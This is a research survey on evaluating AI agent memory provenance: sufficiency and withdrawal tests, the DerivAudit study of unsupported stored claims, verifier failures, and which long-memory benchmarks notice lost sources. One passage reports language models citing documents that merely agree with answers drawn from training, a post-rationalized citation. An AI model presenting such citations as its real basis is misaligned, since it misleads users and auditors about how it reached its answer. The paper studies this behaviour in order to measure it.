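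To test minimality, the evaluator removes sources from a sufficient witness and reruns the verifier. Suppose the memory records {e2, e4, e5} for m1, the hall claim. The other two sources support the claim without the catering quote, so a later withdrawal of the quote would wrongly remove the claim. This test should exclude witnesses that fail the sufficiency test, because an insufficient set usually stays insufficient when sources are removed and would get a perfect minimality score.

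Removing one source at a time takes few checks, but it can miss redundancy when some evidence can defeat a claim. For example, the set {e2, e5, c, r} supports m1 because r cancels the correction in c. If only r is removed, the correction stands and the capacity is 90. If only c is removed, the request in r to ignore the last email seems to refer to e2. Both c and r therefore look necessary, yet m1 still has support when both are removed. For a small witness, the evaluator can find such redundancy by trying every subset.

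Coverage measures whether the memory has recorded all the alternative witnesses for a claim. If R(m1) contains only {e2, e5}, the record is sufficient and minimal but covers only one of two witnesses. When the organisers withdraw the registrations, the agent will drop a claim that the colleague's guess still tentatively supports. The evaluation should remove unneeded sources from each recorded witness before it checks coverage, so that one fault doesn't lower both the minimality and coverage scores.

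Sufficiency and coverage can conflict. When Choudhary asked for sets that each supported a whole summary, the share of receipts that wrongly kept a summary fell from about two-thirds to zero. But only 10 of 59 summaries then had more than one witness, down from 46, and following these receipts meant deleting every summary that a withdrawal affected. The system also stores at most eight witnesses per item. This limit can only make an item look less well supported than it is, so it can cause unnecessary deletions but never stale claims.

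Coverage is the hardest property to score, because the evaluator must know every minimal witness in the log. It must also be scored as of a specific date, because a memory that covered every witness when it wrote a claim may miss one that arrives later. Some claims also change when a new record becomes part of their basis. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stored values such as a list of someone's important contacts, defined as people with at least a certain number of recent meetings. Tracking only the records the writer had cited missed those that later became part of the list's basis.

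### Withdrawing the Lisbon sources

The withdrawal test checks which claims a memory still treats as current after the tester withdraws a source. The tester builds a memory from all five log entries, saves a copy, withdraws a source, and records those claims. The tester then restores the copy before each new withdrawal so that one trial doesn't affect the next.

Withdrawing sources e1 to e5 one at a time, and checking claims m1 and m2 each time, gives ten source-claim pairs. The agent should drop the claim in four of them: m1 when e2 is withdrawn, and m2 when e1, e2 or e4 is withdrawn. Precision is the share of dropped claims that the agent should have dropped, and recall is the share of claims it should have dropped that it did drop.

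| What the memory records, and when it drops a claim | Dropped, out of ten | Precision | Recall | When e3 and e5 go together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses; drops a claim when none is intact | 4 | 100% | 100% | Drops both claims (right) |
| Flat list; drops a claim when any source goes | 8 | 50% | 100% | Drops both claims (right) |
| Flat list; keeps a claim while any source remains | 0 | Undefined | 0% | Keeps both claims (wrong) |
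| Only {e2, e5} for m1 | 6 | 67% | 100% | Drops both claims (right) |
| Only {e2} for m1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | Keeps both claims (wrong) |

The flat list contains eight claim-source pairs, three for m1 and five for m2. With the strict rule, the memory drops a claim in all eight cases, four of them wrongly. With the lenient rule, it never drops a claim, because at least two sources remain after any single withdrawal. Both rules use the same complete and correct list of sources, so all the errors come from information the list leaves out.

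The last row shows why an evaluation should withdraw sources in combination. Suppose a memory wrongly records the venue's email as enough by itself to show that the hall is large enough. It still gives the right result whenever only one source is withdrawn, because e3 and e5 can replace each other. When both are withdrawn, no remaining source gives the number of participants, but the memory still keeps the claim that the hall is large enough.

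However, trying every combination can inflate the precision of a rule that drops too many claims. There are 31 ways to remove at least one of the five entries, which gives 62 pairs of a combination and a claim. The memory should drop the claim in 49 of these pairs. The strict rule drops it in 59, including all 49, so its precision rises from 50% to 83% even though the memory hasn't improved. A fair test needs enough cases where the memory should keep the claim.

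Published scores treat the two kinds of error differently. *PACMI* reports the share of cases in which the system invalidated something it should have kept, and separately the share in which it missed something it should have invalidated. Choudhary also does not add the two together, because serving a stale claim and losing a good one cause different harms. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a "leak" score, the share of affected items still available after a repair. Everything derived from the withdrawn source counts as affected, so leaving m1 available after the colleague takes back the guess would be a leak, even though e5 still supports m1. Their system first withdraws all affected items and then republishes the ones it can rebuild and validate.

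Noticing a change and responding to it correctly are separate abilities. Xu and colleagues express this for MemShift in one equation:

accuracy = (1 − u)·r + u·a

Here u is the share of changed items the memory did not detect, r is the share of detected items it then repaired correctly, and a is the share of undetected items that were correct anyway. If a memory detects 80% of changes, repairs 25% of those correctly, and has correct answers for 10% of the undetected items, its accuracy is 22%. Perfect detection would raise this only to 25%, whereas raising the repair rate to 91%, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to 75%.

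Those repair rates come from the MemShift experiments. Four open-weight models correctly recalculated at most 25% of the changed values that depended on a person's own definitions, while a fixed program got at least 91% right. In one comparison, a memory that never detected a change of definition gave the right value 7.5% of the time, and one that detected nearly every change was right 6.7% of the time. A test that scored only final answers would have rated them about equal.

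Withdrawal also has more than two possible outcomes when a source changes instead of disappearing. *PACMI* uses four states for a memory: active, in need of verification, kept only for history, and superseded. If a hotel sells out, the memory that it had rooms is superseded, and a claim based on that memory needs verification. The old record stays because it still correctly answers questions about what the agent believed last week. A test for corrections should accept "recheck this claim" as a response and then score the recheck separately.

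An agent with a perfect record of how its claims were derived may still respond wrongly when one is withdrawn. RECON includes questions about which conclusions fail after an invalidation and which survive through independent support. When Moharir and colleagues gave models the true dependency graph instead of the case file, accuracy across all of the benchmark's tasks still reached only 54.6%. An evaluation should therefore report the quality of the record separately from the agent's response to withdrawal.

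### Comparison with other lists

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (June 2026) lists six things that an evaluation of memory provenance should assess. Wang and colleagues describe all six as underdeveloped in current evaluations. The eight properties cover some of the six more fully than others.

| Need in the survey | Properties that address it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | Traceability, sufficiency, minimality, coverage | Nothing major |
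| Update history | Order, conservation | Why somebody made a change |
| Conflict resolution | Standing, in part | Which of two equally firm claims to believe |
| Invalidation of stale memories | Withdrawal | Claims that expire without any withdrawal |
| Detection of contamination | Standing; withdrawal, once someone has found the bad source | Finding the bad source |
| Downstream influence | Withdrawal, for stored claims | Effects on the agent's actions |

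The eight properties miss more kinds of stale memory than it first appears. A memory can become stale because time passes, as when a task becomes overdue, or because somebody changes a rule. If the Lisbon organisers decide that the hall must have 30% more places than participants, 95 registrations require 124 places and m1 is false, although every source is intact. None of the eight properties checks whether the memory has recorded the rule behind a conclusion. To cover effects on actions, an evaluator could add the "stale-use" score of Zhao and colleagues, which is the share of later actions that use invalidated information.

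The survey's six needs don't mention alternative witnesses, but the survey discusses them when it explains why one execution can have several defensible dependency graphs. For example, annotators may disagree on whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. One remedy the survey considers is to score against a minimal graph in which every link is necessary, but Wang and colleagues point out that this discards cases where a result has more than one adequate cause. Using all the minimal witnesses as the answer key keeps these cases. Annotators could still disagree about what counts as support, so evaluators would still have to report how often they agreed.

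Ding and colleagues propose five rules that an agent's stored state should obey over its lifetime. Three correspond closely to properties in this section: authority should not grow (standing), deletions should propagate (withdrawal), and provenance should survive (conservation). Two more of the section's properties, traceability and order, contribute to the fourth rule, that one can trace what has to be rolled back. The fifth rule, that information should not spread beyond the users and tasks it was meant for, has no counterpart here because a record of a claim's sources doesn't determine who may use it.

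### Which properties matter for which use

The eight scores shouldn't be combined into one, because crude records do well on several of them. A memory that lists all earlier log entries as the source of every claim passes traceability, order and conservation, and usually sufficiency too. An empty record has no order violations. How much a low score matters depends on what people want from the history.

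The most important properties for corrections are sufficiency, coverage and the response to withdrawal. Sufficiency protects against keeping claims that have lost their support, and coverage protects against losing claims that are still supported. An agent that pays suppliers should probably put sufficiency first, while one that compiles background research can tolerate a few stale claims more easily than large gaps.

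A minimal record of sources is undesirable for deletion, because a user who wants a message forgotten cares about every text that might repeat it, whether or not the message was needed as evidence. *Forget the Lineage* tested this with 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, planted in long conversations. The topics of 13 forgotten secrets could still be found in surviving memories when the system recorded only the three most similar items in the prompt as a memory's sources, but none could be found when it recorded everything in the prompt.

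Summaries of whole sessions, written with earlier summaries in view, were derived from an average of 182 messages each, and forgetting a random 1% of messages erased 73% of all derived memories. If a share p of messages is forgotten, a memory derived from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. At p = 1%, that is 37% for a hundred messages and 96% for four. In the test, only 3.8% of memories written from four messages at a time were erased. Having the model rewrite the lost summaries from the surviving messages also restored the quality of its answers.

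A memory that must serve both purposes therefore needs two lists for each claim, one of everything the writer saw and one of the witnesses that support the claim. Testing the first list also requires searching the memory's text for the deleted information. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) does this with 1,742 questions about 50 dialogues containing requests to forget, and finds that deleted information can still be retrieved.

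An auditor who wants to know why the agent acted as it did most needs traceability, order and conservation in the memory as it was at the time. Coverage matters less, since an alternative that the agent never considered doesn't explain its decision. Someone deciding whether to rely on an unchallenged claim would look first at its standing and then at its witnesses. For m1, checking the capacity again would be more useful than a third count of participants, because both witnesses rely on the same email from the venue.

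## How often does the history support stored claims, and do their citations show it?

Some memory systems attach citations to each stored claim that name the messages it came from. Reliable citations would already provide much of a derivation history. In September 2026, Liu and Zhao checked 400 claims that models had written from long conversations. Nearly half had citations that did not fully support them, but in most of these cases the missing support was elsewhere in the conversation. About a fifth of the claims had no support that the audit could find, and language models acting as verifiers let most of those into memory.

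### Every part of a claim needs support

Liu and Zhao's method, DerivAudit, checks whether stored claims have semantic derivation integrity. A claim has it if the log, as it stood when the claim was written, supports the claim's whole meaning. They split each claim into "semantic obligations", the facts, relations and qualifications that must all have support. For their example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", the obligations include the move, the job, the causal link, and that both events have already happened.

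To judge each obligation, two instances of a language model independently answered three questions: whether the statement was clear enough to be true or false, whether some set of passages established it, and whether some set established the opposite. A fixed rule turned the answers into one of four labels: supported, contradicted, insufficient evidence or ambiguous. An instance that answered yes to the second question also had to list the smallest set of passages that established the statement, called a minimal witness. Another instance, which was not shown where the answers came from, settled disagreements.

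Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of DerivAudit's labels in a sample whose size the paper doesn't give. That agreement is high for this kind of task. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a model that classified citation errors in research reports matched human judgement on 76% of 50 sentences, though it used six categories rather than DerivAudit's four. DerivAudit's labels are least informative about contradictions, because only 4 of the 631 obligations in a detailed count of 160 claims contradicted the log. The audit therefore mainly measures missing support.

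### Support that the citations left out

Half of the 400 claims came from LoCoMo and half from a version of HaluMem, a benchmark of constructed conversations between users and an AI assistant. This version averages about 1,500 turns of dialogue per user (Chen, Niu and colleagues, *HaluMem*, 2025).

DerivAudit judged each claim twice, first with only the passages the writer had cited, then with up to 12 more from a keyword search of the log. The search covered only what came before the claim and excluded earlier stored claims, so one claim could not serve as evidence for another. The models were given the passages in chronological order, with nothing to show which ones the writer had cited.

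| | LoCoMo | HaluMem |
|---|---|---|
| Citations alone support the claim | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Citations are insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of insufficient cases that the wider log repaired | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Citations and wider log together support the claim | 79.5% | 77.0% |

In total, the citations for 187 claims failed the sufficiency test, but the wider log supported 112 of those claims, so treating all 187 as unfounded would have been wrong about 60% of the time. For example, the claim that the Lisbon hall is large enough is sound, but it cites only the venue's email, which is not enough to support it.

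Of the claims that their citations supported, 25 of 107 in LoCoMo and 14 of 94 in HaluMem needed several cited passages combined to support them. A verifier that accepts a claim only if a single passage fully supports it would reject all of these.

People also cite too little. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked reasoning steps written by people with a solver, a program that decides whether one logical formula follows from others. Of the 230 steps that did not follow from the premises their writers had cited, 191 followed from the full list of premises. This 83% repair rate is higher than DerivAudit's 60%, but each logic problem comes with a short, complete list of premises, whereas Liu and Zhao had to search long conversations.

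Their keyword search probably missed some support, because it can overlook passages that say the same thing in other words. If the search reached its limit without finding enough evidence, they counted the claim as unresolved, not unsupported. Nine of the 400 claims ended without a usable label.

Incomplete citations do less harm when they still contain a witness. In the supply-chain experiment by Chae and colleagues, the sources a model recorded covered only about half of the lineage in the longest chains of reasoning. Following them still led to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair, compared with about two-thirds for the same number of randomly chosen links. The model's selection nearly always included enough sources to establish the conclusion by themselves. However, Chae and colleagues gave the model an explicit rule for each conclusion and a list of possible sources. The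 writers in DerivAudit worked from ordinary conversation, and nearly half of their claims had citations without a complete witness.

### Claims that go beyond their sources

After the wider search, 17% to 21% of the claims, depending on the corpus, still had no support. Many of the paper's examples of unsupported claims are close to what somebody said. In one, the log describes a woman who aspires to set up a sports academy and has a supportive social network, but the stored claim describes her as actively building the academy with her network's support for that project.

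In another example, a man called Tim mentions he is learning the violin. Elsewhere, he answers a question about the piano by saying he has played for about four months. The memory records that Tim has been learning the violin for about four months. The models that labelled this claim accepted it when they saw only its citations, but rejected it when they saw more of the conversation.

Such reversals were rare, as the published totals allow at most 12 among the 201 claims that had passed with their citations alone. Under these labels, a citation that passes a careful check is usually sound, but a claim can have a citation and still lack support.

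The mix of poor citations and unfounded claims varies between systems. Hirsch and colleagues examined three "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web, summarise what they find and write a report. They separated hallucinations, which nothing in an agent's input supported, from citation errors. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in one system's final reports, 11% in another's and 95% in the third's. The third system used a much smaller model than the other two systems' main models, which may explain its result. Given this variation, DerivAudit's repair rate of 60% may not apply to other memory products.

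A citation can also support a claim that came from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that answers from what it learned in training and then cites a document that happens to agree. The output looks the same as if the model had used the document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested whether training search agents to give correct answers makes such citations less common. In 12 comparisons covering three agents and four datasets, it found no reliable reduction and one small increase. DerivAudit measures only support, so it would not detect these citations.

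### Verifiers admit most unsupported claims

A memory system could ask a verifier to check every claim before storing it. Liu and Zhao tested this on the 391 claims with usable labels, of which 313 had support and 78 did not. The verifiers were three open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model judged the claims in three settings: with only the citations, with the wider log as well, and with the wider log plus a list of the claim's obligations.

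| Model and setting | Unsupported claims admitted | Supported claims kept | Claims with repaired citations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen, wider log | 80.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen, wider log and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma, citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma, wider log | 76.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemma, wider log and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
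| Llama, citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Llama, wider log | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama, wider log and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

The last column covers the 112 claims that had support only in the wider log. Showing the verifier more of the log clearly helped it keep these claims, but it also made Gemma and Llama admit more unsupported ones. Listing the obligations lowered Gemma's rate of admitting unsupported claims to 59.0%, while Llama's stayed above its starting point. Qwen went from admitting 66 of 78 unsupported claims to admitting 60, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.24).

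Without a verifier, 20% of the stored claims would be unsupported. The best setting, Gemma with the obligations, would reduce this to about 14% but would also discard 19 sound claims. Llama with the wider log would reduce it only to 19%.

The rates can't be compared between models, because the researchers tuned a threshold for Qwen but used plain yes-or-no verdicts for the other two. They also don't show how the strongest current models would perform. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain the poor results. If 4% of the sound claims had been mislabelled as unsound, about a dozen of the 78 claims labelled unsound would actually be sound. Even if Gemma had admitted all of those in its best setting, it would still have admitted about half of the rest.

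Verifiers can look much better on short synthetic texts than on conversations. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a model rate each claim five times on how strongly the context supports it, and stored the claim if the average reached 0.7. Half of the claims in their tests were deliberately false. On short synthetic texts, the share of false claims in memory fell from 50% to 1.2%. On LoCoMo conversations, where each false claim had one detail changed, the share fell only to 34.1%, and the method rejected 42% of the true claims.

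*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks new values with a rule instead of a model. The rule accepts a value only if its content words appear in the cited passage in the same order. In their test, it accepted all 60 genuine values and rejected all 179 altered ones, while a Qwen verifier accepted 72 of the altered values. The alterations were inserted negations, reordered words and words from outside the source, all of which break the rule. But the rule would also reject "the hall is large enough", since those words appear in none of the Lisbon sources. And it could accept "four months" as the time Tim has been learning the violin, because he said those words.

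### The distributed-evidence paradox

Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of four examples to find out why verifiers miss unsupported claims. Each set had a valid and an invalid claim, and each claim appeared once with its relevant passages close together and once with them scattered through the conversation. In the invalid cases, the individual facts were plausible but nothing supported the relation between them. When the passages were scattered, Qwen detected only 8.6% of the invalid claims without a list of obligations and 11.4% with one.

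They call this the distributed-evidence paradox. Valid claims often need evidence from several places, but an unsupported claim is also harder to reject when it combines plausible facts from different places. In the Boston example, a verifier that finds both the move and the job in the log may overlook that nobody connected them.

Further experiments tested whether Qwen was simply ignoring distant passages. When the researchers removed every set of passages that could support a claim, 88% to 100% of the affected decisions changed to rejection. Removing only redundant passages never wrongly changed a decision. Qwen also rejected nearly every claim when the log contained an explicit correction. A final test showed that plausible facts had led Qwen to accept invalid claims. It accepted 65% to 88% of these claims, depending on the form of the check, but at most 10% after the researchers replaced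 the facts with irrelevant text of the same length in the same positions.

The same verifier may therefore suit some of the eight properties better than others. Qwen detected when necessary sources were missing, as a minimality or withdrawal test requires, but it accepted unsupported combinations, which a sufficiency test should catch.

Checking each fact separately misses more unsupported relations, because every fact can be true when only the relation between them is false. On a larger set of 512 examples, Qwen caught 60.8% of unsupported relations when it judged claims as a whole but 16.5% when it judged their facts one by one. Gemma's rate fell from 93.7% to zero. An evaluator who splits stored text into single statements should therefore treat the relations between them as statements too, although this did not work reliably. When the relations were listed along with the facts, Qwen accepted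 94.9% of the valid claims that needed several passages, but Gemma rejected all 39 of them.

Stronger models have similar difficulties. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao et al., 2026) tested eight commercial models on scientific claims written so that the most noticeable part was correct but another part was wrong. All eight rejected fewer of these than of ordinary false claims. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 94.1% to 88.7% on clinical-trial reports, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's fell from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts. The models improved consistently when given the relevant facts one by one with an explanation of how they combined, but not when given only the facts. Stricter instructions made Gemini reject more claims of every kind, including true ones.

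Models can also supply a missing link themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026) includes an argument that leaves out the rule connecting two facts to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it.

### Asking a verifier for more checks

More detailed checking can cause a verifier to reject supported claims. Liu and Zhao kept each supported claim and its evidence the same, but asked each verifier to check two or four additional statements that the audit had already found to be true.

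| Additional statements | Qwen admits | Gemma admits | Llama admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| Two | 98.7% | 12.1% | Not tested |
| Four | 98.1% | 2.6% | 35.5% |

They call the effect accumulated verification noise. It also affected Qwen, whose support score fell for 98.7% of the claims with four additional statements, but rarely far enough to change the decision.

Independent mistakes would not produce such a steep fall. At a 5% error rate per check, about 81% of the original admissions would remain after four checks, but Gemma kept less than 3%. Another possible explanation is that the additional statements came from other stored claims about the same conversation, while the evidence was still that of the original claim. If that evidence did not include the passages behind the new statements, rejection by a strict verifier would be reasonable.

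*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting a claim into parts helps only when each part has its own matching evidence. Repeating the experiment with evidence for every additional statement would show how much of the fall is noise.

### What happens after a claim is stored

A claim that was accurate when a model first wrote it can change as the memory system rewrites it. Liu and Zhao followed claims through four rounds of rewriting and counted changes in when an event happened and in whether it was planned, uncertain or already done.

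| Claims that had changed | Gemma, at first writing | Gemma, round 4 | Qwen, at first writing | Qwen, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 8.4% | 69.7% | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Certainty | 15.8% | 78.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao call these figures descriptive because the number of citations, the writers' settings and the set of claims also varied between rounds. The figures therefore do not show how much rewriting contributed to the change.

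Better-controlled experiments show that a single rewrite can remove information about time. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) compared statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary, and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the first form to a plain "works" and left the second unchanged, and it never did the reverse. The same loss occurred for 49 of 128 statements in Mem0, 47 of 95 in Graphiti and 62 of 90 in Letta.

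The lost wording affected some models' later decisions. GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of notes with "works" and 40% of notes with "is working". One other model showed the opposite pattern, and several showed no difference.

Repeated rewriting can also make a memory less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in a set without memory. After ten rounds of updating a memory from past solutions, it solved 52.6% of them.

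To measure the effect on later answers, Liu and Zhao gave each model the correct version of a memory, a distorted version or no memory, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The distorted version raised the rate of wrong answers by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points. The researchers had chosen questions that depended on that one memory, so large effects were likely, and the figures don't measure how often such errors occur in normal use. Still, the results show that wrongly rejecting a claim can do as much harm as storing a false one. If Gemma rejected claims as readily in practice as it did with four additional checks, it would keep out false memories mainly by leaving the agent with hardly any memories.

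## Would existing long-memory benchmarks notice lost provenance?

Developers usually compare memory systems by their scores on a few public benchmarks. Most of these scores depend only on how an agent answers questions, so a memory could lose every record of its sources and still score as well as before. Some newer benchmarks can detect certain losses of this kind. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, also scores the sources that a system cites.

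### What the benchmarks measure

LoCoMo and LongMemEval appear most often in published comparisons. LoCoMo's questions cover single facts, combinations of facts, dates and common sense, and some are meant to mislead the system. Its original scoring measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer (Li, Guo et al., 2026, *Locomo-Plus*). *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) uses chats between a user and an assistant. GPT-4o grades the answers, and its grades matched human experts' grades more than 97% of the time.

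*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chats with records of AI agents working on websites. The memory system returns text for each question, and one fixed model answers from that text, so no system gains points from a stronger answering model. The paper also describes BEAM, whose chats can run to ten million tokens (words or parts of words), as covering recall, change and false premises.

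*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, which splits long texts and dialogues into pieces and gives them to the agent in order. HaluMem (Chen and colleagues) scores the memory as well as the answers. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, which penalises outdated information. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) examines how a change to one fact affects others.

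| Benchmark | What the system receives | Questions | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Conversations between two people, 28 sessions on average | 7,512 | Answers |
| LongMemEval | Chats with an assistant, about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens | 500 | Answers, and retrieval if the system reveals it |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Records of 100 or about 500 web tasks | 451 | Answers and speed |
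| BEAM | Chats with an assistant, 124,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 | Answers |
| MemoryAgentBench | Documents, novels and dialogues in pieces | 2,071 | Answers, classifications, recommendations and summaries |
| HaluMem | Chats of 20 invented users, about 160,000 or 1 million tokens each | 3,467 | Stored memories, updates and answers, separately |
| Memora | Chats of 10 invented users over a week, a month or a quarter | 600 | Valid information present, outdated information absent |
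| MEME | 100 histories of about 35,000 tokens | 684 | Answers, for some tasks both before and after a change |

### Two memories with the same answers

In the Lisbon example, an agent that stored only the sentence "the hall is large enough" answers a question about the hall just as well as an agent that also kept the full derivation history, so a grader gives both full marks.

The same holds for any number of questions and any method of grading. Let A(M, q) be the answer an agent gives to question q with memory M. A benchmark with n questions calculates

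score(M) = f(A(M, q₁), …, A(M, qₙ))

where f is the scoring rule. If a second memory, M′, leads to the same answer to every question, the scores are equal, even if M′ has no source records at all. A more accurate grader changes only f, so it can't separate the two memories. More questions help only if at least one has an answer that depends on the missing records.

By Acar and colleagues' criterion for database results, a long-memory benchmark score contains too little information to show whether a memory still records its sources.

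The argument depends on the answers being the same, and they may not be. Source labels changed what agents did in AuthMem-Bench, so losing the labels would have changed the results there. A benchmark with the right kind of questions can therefore detect lost provenance. Even then, a lower score has many possible causes, such as a failed search or a mistake by the answering model.

The next table applies this reasoning to the eight properties proposed earlier. "Tested" means part of the published score checks the property directly. "Indirect" means losing the property can lower the score, but so can other faults. "Blind" means no part of the published score is designed to detect its loss.

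| Benchmark | Traceability | Sufficiency | Minimality | Coverage | Standing | Order | Withdrawal | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind |
| LongMemEval | Indirect | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Indirect | Blind |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind |
| BEAM | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Indirect | Blind |
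| MemoryAgentBench | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Indirect | Blind |
| HaluMem | Indirect | Indirect | Blind | Blind | Indirect | Blind | Indirect | Blind |
| Memora | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Indirect | Blind |
| MEME | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Tested | Blind |
| MemDerive | Tested | Tested | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Blind | Tested | Blind |

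For MemDerive, the first four columns concern the citations that come with an answer, because the benchmark cannot access the stored record. These are judgements about what the benchmarks score today, though their data could support scoring more than that.

### Evidence labels and retrieval

LongMemEval records where the evidence for each answer is. Its annotators split every answer into one or more evidence statements, hid each statement in a chat session and marked its position. Evaluators can use these labels to calculate recall@k, the share of the relevant items that appear among the first k items a system retrieves. A system that answers correctly without retrieving the right session would get a low retrieval score.

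This works well when a system retrieves original messages, but less well for stored claims, because the evaluator has to know which session a claim came from before comparing it with the labels. Suppose a system retrieves only the sentence "the hall is large enough". If the memory has kept a link to the venue's email, the evaluator can count a match. Without the link, the evaluator must either count a miss or leave the system out. Wu, Wang and colleagues calculate retrieval scores only for systems that expose what they retrieve, so a memory that has lost its sources may have no retrieval score.

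Recall@k also measures what a system retrieves for a question, which can differ from what supports a stored claim. A search could return the venue's email because it mentions the hall, even if the memory wrongly lists the catering quote as the claim's source.

Many published comparisons omit retrieval scores. *Agent Zero Memory*, for example, reports only answer scores. Mixing the two can also mislead. The paper notes that Supermemory's headline figure is recall among 15 retrieved items, which is higher than its answer accuracy.

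LongMemEval-V2 has even more thorough labels. For each question, a coding agent proposed every task record that contained the answer, and human experts checked the proposals. Wu, Ji and colleagues used these labels to build the histories, but they report only accuracy and speed. A system that returns a correct sentence without its origin therefore gets full credit if the fixed model can answer the question from that sentence.

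### Questions about time, change and missing information

Some benchmark questions seem to require a history. LongMemEval includes questions about when things happened and about facts that have changed, as well as 30 false-premise questions that the system should decline to answer.

Questions about time reveal when a memory has lost dates. If a memory stores "the user visited the dentist" without a date, the agent can't work out how long ago the visit was. But a date is only one part of a derivation history. An agent could use the entry "Final count on 3 May: 95" to answer any question about time, even though the entry doesn't record that the number came from the registration tool.

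Knowledge-update questions usually ask for the newest value, so a system that overwrites the old value can still answer them, although overwriting can erase the reason for the change. For example, a memory that replaces the venue's capacity of 120 with 98 can give the current capacity even if it no longer records who corrected the figure. *Agent Zero Memory* argues that systems that overwrite discard the provenance of a correction, "exactly what knowledge-update questions probe", but it seems mistaken about what those questions probe.

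MemoryAgentBench's FactConsolidation test gives agents pairs of contradictory facts, with instructions to prefer the later one. Some questions combine several facts, such as where someone's spouse died, so an update to who the spouse is should change the answer. A memory that always keeps the newest statement would do well on this test. In the Lisbon example, that memory would also replace the final count of 95 if a colleague later wrote "I think about 100 will come". The test therefore rewards a rule that ignores a claim's standing, and can't detect when that standing is lost.

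False-premise questions catch some invented memories. If a system has wrongly stored that the user owns a boat, a question about the boat may reveal the error. But these questions make up only 6% of LongMemEval, and they concern information that never appeared in the history, so they don't detect when a system has kept a true claim but lost the record of its source.

Memora deals with outdated information more directly. Each question comes with a list of valid facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated facts that it must leave out. Three models judge each item by majority vote, and they agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time on average. The score is

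FAMA = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

where P is the share of required facts in the answer, F is the share of outdated facts that the answer leaves out, and λ is the share of the question's items that concern outdated facts. Suppose a question about the hall has three required facts and one outdated fact, the old capacity. An answer that includes all three but also relies on the old capacity has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 0.25, so it scores 0.75. A scoring rule that looked only for the required facts would give it 1.

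Memora would thus detect an agent that keeps using the venue's first capacity figure. It would not detect the loss of the email that corrected the figure, because a memory that contains only the new number scores 1. An auditor would prefer an answer such as "the venue first said 120, then corrected it to 98", but that answer might lose points for mentioning the old capacity.

Memora is a harder test of memory than its predecessors. Uddin and colleagues calculate that a question requires an average of 1.3 earlier sessions in LoCoMo, 1.9 in LongMemEval and 28.4 in the longest version of Memora. When an answer depends on more sessions, a gap in the memory is more likely to cause a visible error. But the score still doesn't show whether the gap was in the facts or in the record of where they came from.

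### Scoring the stored memories

HaluMem avoids part of the same-answer problem because its evaluators inspect the stored memories. After each session, they compare what the system has stored with a reference list of what it should have stored, and check whether it has applied the changes announced in the session. They score answers separately. On the shorter version of the benchmark, Mem0 answered 53.0% of the questions correctly. That score alone would not have shown where the problem began, but the other checks showed that Mem0 had extracted 42.9% of the reference memories and applied 25.5% of the updates.

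To score extraction, the evaluators need a list of the memories that came from each session, so a system has to keep at least that much provenance. Zep's programming interface offered no such list, and the results table has dashes for Zep's extraction. Memobase had the same limitation, but Chen and colleagues ran it locally and read its database. Zep may keep links to its sources that the interface doesn't reveal, so a dash doesn't prove that it has lost them. Still, poor traceability could remove a system from the comparison instead of lowering its score.

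Within a session, HaluMem compares the text of memories. It would catch a memory that turned "I might move to Boston" into "the user moved to Boston", if the grader detects the difference. It doesn't score citations, so it would miss a correct memory with the wrong citation. For updates, the reference list pairs each old fact with its replacement. If a venue corrects its capacity, HaluMem can check that the memory contains the new number, but it would check the claim "the hall is large enough" only if the list included that claim as a separate update.

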